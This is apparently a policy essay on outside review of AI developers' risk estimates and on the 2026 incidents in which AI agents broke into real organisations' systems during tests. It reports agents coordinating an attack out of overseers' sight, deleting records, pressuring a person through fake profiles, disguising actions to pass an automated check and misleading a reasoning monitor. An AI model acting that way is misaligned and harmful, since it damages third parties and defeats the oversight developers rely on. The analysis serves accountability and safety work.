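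The terms have since changed. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

Anthropic can still remove confidential information. The first result of this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended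 on it.

In March, by contrast, Anthropic had redacted only five passages of its report, and those passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. The new access probably gives METR a better basis for its judgment, but it leaves the public more dependent on METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not an adequate check on Anthropic. He thinks that METR staff who deal with Anthropic would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It also acknowledges that developers have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research.

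These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May 2026, for example, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its verdict on automated research. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all three of these reviews. Concluding that a risk Anthropic called "low" was in fact high would be a harder test of METR's independence.

### When Anthropic must seek a review

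Anthropic's own policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions.

| | Light redactions | Extensive redactions |
|---|---|---|
| No model has crossed the threshold | Optional | Optional |
| A model has crossed the threshold | Optional | Required |

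The rule makes some sense for a lightly redacted report, since any expert can read and criticise it. It is harder to defend for a heavily redacted report on a model that Anthropic places below the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly places a model there, the review that might have caught the mistake isn't required.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can fill this gap. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of management and investors, and they own no shares in the company. According to Anthropic, a policy change on 29 April 2026 allowed the Trust to request a public or private outside review of all or part of any risk report. The Trust, the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each declare a report significantly redacted.

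Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve them. Reviewing organisations, the individuals involved and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and their superiors also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Friendship doesn't disqualify a reviewer, so these rules answer only part of Gyges' objection.

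The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust see a report, but hasn't committed to this. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These rules were current on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

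Anthropic's August 2026 report did not go through this process before publication. Mowshowitz noted that the Trust could have requested a review but had not, and thought it should at least do so next time. METR later read the private version while working inside the company, and found a difference relevant to the threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic said publicly and privately about how much AI had sped up its research. The public version said the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

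The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But doubling the pace of AI progress is one of the two ways a model can cross Anthropic's threshold, and someone reading only the public version could not have known whether the speed-up was 1.3 or 1.97. METR's findings appeared nearly three months after the report.

### What other developers allow

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies that made them. METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and wrote a private report for each company. According to METR, the companies decided which confidential evidence it could make public but had no editorial control. These terms were better than those METR had for its March review of Anthropic's report.

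The pilot covered one threat at four companies. It didn't review each company's own verdict, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks don't call for such a review. In September 2026, companies including Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge's value will depend on what the auditors can see and publish, and on whether employees feel free to answer their questions. The latter is less certain now that OpenAI has dismissed METR's technical contact.

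### A trial with pollution auditors

There is good experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private firm each year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years.

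They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system, and the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
3. Engineers returned to a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

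Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore missed at least 88% of offenders. Many of their readings were just below the legal limit, as you would expect if auditors had falsified them.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the difference did not come only from better auditors. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution follows a bell curve, a cut of that size would move a factory from the median to about the 42nd percentile of earlier pollution levels. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator.

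The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues made them together.

Anthropic chooses its reviewers, as the factories did, although the Trust has to approve them. An independent body could instead collect a fee from every developer, keep a list of qualified reviewers and assign them at random. Reviewers would then have less reason to fear losing future work over a harsh verdict. Random assignment would achieve less than in Gujarat, because few organisations have the skills to review a frontier developer. If only three could do the work, each would soon be assigned to the same developer again. But the developer could no longer replace a critical reviewer with a friendlier one.

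Repeat measurements are harder to apply to catastrophic risk, because nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe the way an engineer can measure a chimney's smoke again a few weeks later. A second team could still check many of the facts in a risk report, such as how many employees gave each answer in a survey, what share of internal use the monitors cover, and whether a model gets the same score when someone else runs the test. If the team checked one fact in five at random, it would have a 67% chance of catching a reviewer who had let five false statements through. Even with accurate facts, rating the risk "very low" would still depend on judgment.

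The trial also dealt mainly with dishonesty. The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure smoke, but many apparently chose not to report it honestly. AI reviewers often don't know how to measure what matters, such as whether a model can conceal its goals, and changing who pays them wouldn't help with that. The factories also had a regulator that could punish them, whereas a reviewer's criticism of an AI developer may lead only to bad publicity.

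### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

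- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Anthropic's policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for much worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence, and the company deals with the legal definition in separate documents. A rating of "very low" under the policy therefore doesn't measure the risk that California's SB 53 describes. Suppose, for illustration, that an incident with ten times as many victims is a tenth as likely. An incident with at least 50 victims would then be 20,000 times as likely as one with at least a million.

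Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though they don't have to involve any.

Some of the most dangerous uses of AI may take place inside the companies that develop it, so SB 53 also covers models that the public can't use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. State officials could compare these summaries with what a company says publicly, but outside researchers can't, because the public has no right to see them.

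SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban may be easier to apply to numbers than to words. A company that published a risk of 1 in 100,000 when its own analysts had calculated 1 in 100 would obviously be contradicting them, but if it published "very low", it could say it meant 1 in 100. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer the vaguer wording, although the exception should protect an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

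The whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, might not qualify. Covered employees may tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger, and the company may not punish them for it. The listed recipients do not include journalists or private reviewers such as METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

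### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

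The European Union requires more. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

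Signatories to the code must estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk. They can use numbers, words or a mixture, such as a rating of "moderate" or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. They must also use qualified, independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they searched early and could not find anyone suitable.

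| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | When a company signs |
| Developer must assess catastrophic or systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer must state a numerical probability | No | No | No |
| Developer must use outside evaluators | No | No | Yes, with exceptions |

The EU code comes closest to requiring a numerical estimate, because signatories must consider probability and severity separately. But a signatory could comply by rating a risk "unlikely" without deciding whether that means 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

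Enforcement has hardly begun. The RAISE Act can't lead to penalties before 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general has been able to enforce SB 53 since January. No penalty under it appears to be public, though an undisclosed investigation could be under way.

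In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this and said the group had misread the framework, whose wording was ambiguous. When a law holds developers to their own frameworks, vague wording makes it harder to penalise them for violations.

Congress could also replace the state laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz was unsure it would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

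### The record an auditor needs

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI developers is premature, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. A developer could make its estimates easier to audit now by keeping a better record of how it reached them. The following invented record covers one event:

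| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and period | By 30 June 2027, an AI agent in use at the company copies itself to outside computers and runs there for at least 24 hours |
| Systems and conditions | All models in internal use before that date, with the present safeguards |
| Sealed first estimates | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1% and 8% |
| Revisions | One person moves from 1% to 0.6% after learning about a second network barrier |
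| Dissent | The person at 8% believes agents can already get past both barriers, and explains why |
| Evidence withheld | Two security tests. The outside reviewer's estimate is 1% with them and 3% without them |
| What would change the verdict | An escape that lasts over an hour, or monitors that catch fewer than 80% of staged escapes |

The event needs to be specific enough that two people would later agree on whether it happened. An escape is easier to define than a catastrophe, and a company would need separate entries for the steps that lead from an escape to a catastrophe.

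The company can prove that nobody has altered the sealed estimates by using a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string. Each person puts an estimate and some random text into a file, and the company gives the auditor the string at once and the file later. Without the random text, someone could work out the estimate by hashing every likely number.

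In this example the median is 0.5% and the average is about 2%, and almost all of the difference comes from one person's estimate. An auditor would want to question that person first, but the public doesn't need to know who it is.

An auditor can also test for pressure if every revision is kept. Suppose eight people change their estimates after a meeting and all eight lower them. If each were equally likely to move up or down, independently of the others, this would happen 1 time in 256. But all eight may have learned the same reassuring fact, so the auditor also needs their reasons. If one wrote "second network barrier" and seven wrote nothing, the auditor should ask what else happened in the meeting.

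Some evidence will have to stay secret, but a reviewer can show how much it affects the result by publishing two risk estimates, one based on all the evidence and one based only on public evidence. In the example, the secret tests reduce the reviewer's estimate from 3% to 1%. A reader who distrusts the reviewer can use the higher figure. If the two estimates were 1% and 1.1%, the secrecy would hardly matter.

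The company should write down in advance which events would change its verdict, and name someone outside the release team to check for them. It should also set a deadline for a new estimate, such as 30 days after one of those events. If an agent escaped for three hours in March 2027, the company could still argue that the risk was low, but it would have to do so within 30 days, in a record that included its original promise to reconsider.

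## What the incidents of 2026 did to the estimates

In the summer of 2026, several developers found that their AI models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, so the incidents didn't prove any published risk estimate wrong. But low estimates depend partly on a developer noticing when its models misbehave, and Anthropic had missed its own incidents for months.

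### The break-ins

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI says AI model hacked another company's systems during internal test*). Outside investigators found that multiple agents had coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved (findings republished by beSpacific, 2026). Other disclosures followed.

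| Disclosed in 2026 | By | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three Claude models entered outside systems in separate tests |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic and OpenAI models acted against real people and organisations |
| August | Meta | A model entered another company's systems |
| September | Anthropic | A fourth Claude model had done the same in January |
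| September | Google | Gemini entered real companies' systems |

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) mentions Meta's disclosure, and The Indian Express reported Google's.

In Anthropic's four cases, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice computer, in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted some records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target after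 it tried and failed to abandon the task.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had similar problems with both companies' models (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 reportedly created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the person overseeing a software project (Casar, *Oversight letter to Anthropic regarding security incidents*).

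### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April.

That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and found the January incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

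Finding the four known cases again is only limited evidence that the search worked, because a search that misses a quarter of serious incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). Anthropic could learn more by hiding a few dozen staged incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

### What Anthropic concluded about its models

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It now identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing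 a task even when this could cause harm.

The case against Mythos 5 came partly from experiments. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Given clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its behaviour. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

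Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but treated the attack as permitted. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it did not have permission. The internal research model may have stopped by chance, because it carried on in most of the reruns.

Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that the models had coordinated, concealed their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise. It considered the behaviour a more severe form of problems it already knew about. That finding doesn't cover the UK case, which Anthropic had not yet assessed. An agent that invents identities to influence a stranger is willing to deceive outsiders, but that is different from hiding misconduct from its developer.

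Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning that everything was simulated also convinced the monitor. This is the most worrying result for the risk estimate. The August estimate relied heavily on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight on purpose. Mythos 5 apparently misled a monitor without trying to, so a model can escape notice even if Claim 1 is true.

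Other safeguards did better. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour in tests. The cybersecurity filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents, but the models in the exercises ran without those filters, as is standard when testing hacking ability.

### Casar's letters

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask for the logs and answers to a series of questions. Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions.

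The most important unanswered question for a risk estimate was how often models used inside Anthropic had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, because an outsider could use the answer to begin to calculate a rate. Casar also asked whether anybody at Anthropic or its testing partner had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and whether Anthropic would hold back large training runs until METR had finished investigating. He objected that nobody outside the company could check its assurance that its usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents. He also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught them.

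Anthropic's assessment later that month addressed part of this. It included the results of the experiments, and Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyse. The assessment also showed that Casar had been right to ask whether there were only three incidents.

### Was "low" a sound response?

Anthropic published its August risk report between the first disclosures and this fuller assessment. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain, but said its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision, according to Mythos 5's review of the draft, which Anthropic requested and published with the report (The Next Web).

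The two positions are compatible. An argument can imply a very low risk if it is sound, and the incidents can make it more likely that the argument is unsound. The total risk then rises, as in Ord and colleagues' formula. A simplified example shows this for an argument that assumes good detection.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous tendency. It watches the model for months and sees no sign of one. If its monitoring would catch such a tendency 90% of the time, the chance that the tendency exists falls to 1.1%. If its monitoring would catch it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2%. The developer is 95% sure that its monitoring is good, so its estimate is:

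0.95 × 1.1% + 0.05 × 8.2% ≈ 1.5%

The developer then discovers that it missed a serious incident of another kind. Good monitoring would miss such an incident 10% of the time, and poor monitoring 80% of the time. The odds that its monitoring is good therefore fall by a factor of eight, from 19 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, or 70%:

0.70 × 1.1% + 0.30 × 8.2% ≈ 3.2%

| What the developer knows | Chance that monitoring is good | Chance of a dangerous tendency |
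|---|---|---|
| No sign of trouble | 95% | 1.5% |
| It missed one incident | 70% | 3.2% |
| It missed three independent incidents | 4% | 7.9% |

The estimate more than doubles after one missed incident, even though the incident is not direct evidence about the dangerous tendency. It rises because the months without a detected incident are now weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic's incidents shared a testing partner and the same kind of configuration mistake, so they are closer to one miss than to several independent ones.

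The size of the change also depends on what the monitors covered. Anthropic's main monitors covered its employees' use of its models, while the incidents took place in tests. If no monitor covered those tests, the incidents show little about how well the monitors work, but they do show that Anthropic's models could do serious things while unmonitored.

This matters for one of the August report's arguments, which *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* breaks into four steps. A model trying to cause harm through Anthropic's internal systems would probably need several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then prevent the harm. If each step holds 95% of the time given the ones before it, all four hold 81% of the time, and 19% of the harm gets through. If the second step holds only 60% of the time, 49% of the harm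 gets through.

Mowshowitz thinks "very low" would have been misleading at best. He points out that Anthropic had failed to notice models hacking real websites, even though it argued that it would notice seriously misaligned models. The example supports a label higher than "very low", but it can't show whether "low" or his preferred "medium" was right, since neither has a number attached.

Anthropic also had an earlier reason to doubt its monitoring. In an updated version of its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, it acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that this standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models". A developer that took this warning seriously would have been less than 95% sure of its monitoring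 at the start of the summer.

The rating did not change again when the September assessment found that the misalignment was worse than Anthropic had first reported. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the risk at "low" and referred to the August reasoning. Better results from newer models may justify this, since they could roughly offset the worse findings about Mythos 5. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what this implied for real systems.

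### Eleven months without biological filters

The August report also disclosed a failure in the filters that Anthropic uses to stop its models from helping anybody make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the failure had nothing to do with a model's goals. About 50,000 people had access, and they had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors did not screen them well enough to stop a would-be attacker.

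After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not stated |
| Contractors assigned to probe for dangerous answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Other contractors | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The middle row is the weakest part of the check. Even though staff found nothing in 30 random transcripts, it's plausible that up to about 9% of the 378, or roughly 35, were concerning. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and someone hired to probe for dangerous answers would have had an excuse to ask for them. A small team could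 read the other 348 transcripts in a few days.

Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms, so the company raised its February risk estimate for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes. This was the right kind of correction, because a risk estimate should reflect what could have happened as well as what did.

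The gap also matters for Anthropic's other verdicts. The company concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A separate case made this more plausible. In April, after an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to its models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic ended their access to that model within 90 minutes of learning about it, but their access to its models had gone unnoticed for several weeks.

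### OpenAI's lessons and pauses

On 20 July, the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which gives lessons from an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. It reports that earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for ways around it. In one case, the model published results on a public website after its user had told it to post them only internally. In another, it disguised what it was doing to get past an automated check. The model's actions could look acceptable individually even when the full sequence was unacceptable.

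OpenAI's tests before internal use had not revealed this. The company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the weeks since.

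That reassurance covered only internal use of one model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later acknowledged that the company's monitoring at the time did not cover every training run and test in which models could use tools. According to Casar's account of OpenAI's technical report, an internal team also saw the agents' unauthorised communication in late May but did not escalate it. Better monitoring would not have prevented that failure, because the team had already seen the evidence.

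On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. It also strengthened the barriers between its research systems and the internet, and introduced monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also describes this procedure. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour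 after detection. That is much shorter than the Hugging Face attack, which lasted several days, but still a long time for software that works at machine speed.

When OpenAI announced these changes, it had only started to put the stronger security requirements in place, and a significant number of training runs and tests involving its Astra model remained paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. It also planned to revise its Preparedness Framework so that the safeguards would cover training as well as release. eWeek reports that OpenAI had not said when its largest run would resume.

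If a model got past the new barriers, the breach would be hard to interpret. It would show that the barriers could still fail, but if the new monitoring caught it quickly, that would suggest detection had improved. An outsider would need to know how long the model had access and what detected the breach.

Pausing is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement. Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did not pause, and argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. That argument was weak in August, because Anthropic's own models had broken into outside systems in tests that ran without some of those safeguards. But a pause doesn't show how likely a developer thinks a catastrophe is, and OpenAI had published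 no overall estimate of catastrophic risk that the incidents could change.

### Compared with an accident board

Both companies investigated themselves first and then invited outsiders. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI. METR's agreement with Anthropic lasts at least eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

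The table compares these arrangements with the NTSB's investigations of air accidents.

| | Company's own review | Invited outsiders | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Whatever the company has kept | Whatever the company agrees to share | Can demand documents and testimony by law |
| Independence | None | Separate organisation that relies on the company for access | Government agency separate from the regulator and the industry |
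| Publication | Company decides | Depends on the agreement, usually with a right to redact | Publishes its findings and much of the evidence |
| Follow-up | Company decides | No formal power | Makes public recommendations, but cannot enforce them |

The difference in scope may matter most. The investigators at OpenAI concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The main period therefore did not include the warning, which staff did not escalate in May. After Columbia, by contrast, the accident board examined how NASA had treated years of earlier foam strikes and based its main criticisms on that history.

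A reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the investigators' account of their work at OpenAI, argued that nobody should call it independent because OpenAI could refuse future access, stop providing free use of its models or invite somebody else next time. The reader described the incentives fairly but didn't identify anything the investigators got wrong. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so.

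METR staff Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that raised the rating, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. A separate team had much wider access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). That team agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. With private data, the team could question a specific claim while accepting the overall verdict, which would have been much harder from the public report.

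### An investigation body for AI

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board. Such a board could order a developer to preserve its logs, interview staff in private and publish what it found. After the incidents of 2026, it could have asked OpenAI what happened to the warning in May and required Anthropic to provide the figures that Casar requested. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer. California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious incidents but did not create a body to investigate them.

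The US has tried a weaker version for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up under a 2021 presidential order, brought together officials and experts from private companies. It had no power to compel evidence, but it produced a highly critical report on Microsoft in 2024 because Microsoft cooperated. In January 2025, the government dismissed all the board's members. An AI board would be harder to remove if Congress created it by law, and it would need legal power to compel evidence when a developer refused to cooperate.

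Secrecy is a serious objection, because logs of a break-in can contain attack methods and commercially valuable research, and a central collection would attract thieves. A board could examine the most sensitive logs on the developer's premises and publish a more general account. Mythos 5 similarly argued, in its review of Anthropic's August report, that the company could have published an abstract version of one incident instead of removing all mention of it. Mythos 5 considered that incident among the most informative about alignment and criticised the omission.

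Developers might also search less thoroughly for incidents if finding one led to an investigation and lawsuits. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without a legal order, and a company that expected punishment might have stopped after the first 141,000. US aviation law partly addresses this problem by barring the use of NTSB accident reports in lawsuits for damages. An AI law could similarly bar the use of incident reports, and could penalise developers for destroying or failing to keep logs rather than for what the logs contain.

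Finding staff would also be difficult. The people best able to interpret a model's behaviour mostly work for developers or for the few organisations that already depend on developers for access. A public body could pay for its own access and bar its investigators from joining a developer for some time afterwards, but the bar would make recruitment even harder.

Finally, an accident board may be too slow. When the NTSB issued its recommendations on the 737 MAX, about 11 months after the first crash, the aircraft's basic design was still the same. Anthropic, by contrast, had already tested two newer models by the time it published its September assessment. An AI board would have to publish preliminary findings within weeks and concentrate on causes that outlast a particular model, such as missing logs, untested barriers and warnings that never reach the people who could act on them. It would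 also have to choose a few cases. A workable rule might be to investigate whenever a model enters a system its developer doesn't control, even if nobody is harmed.
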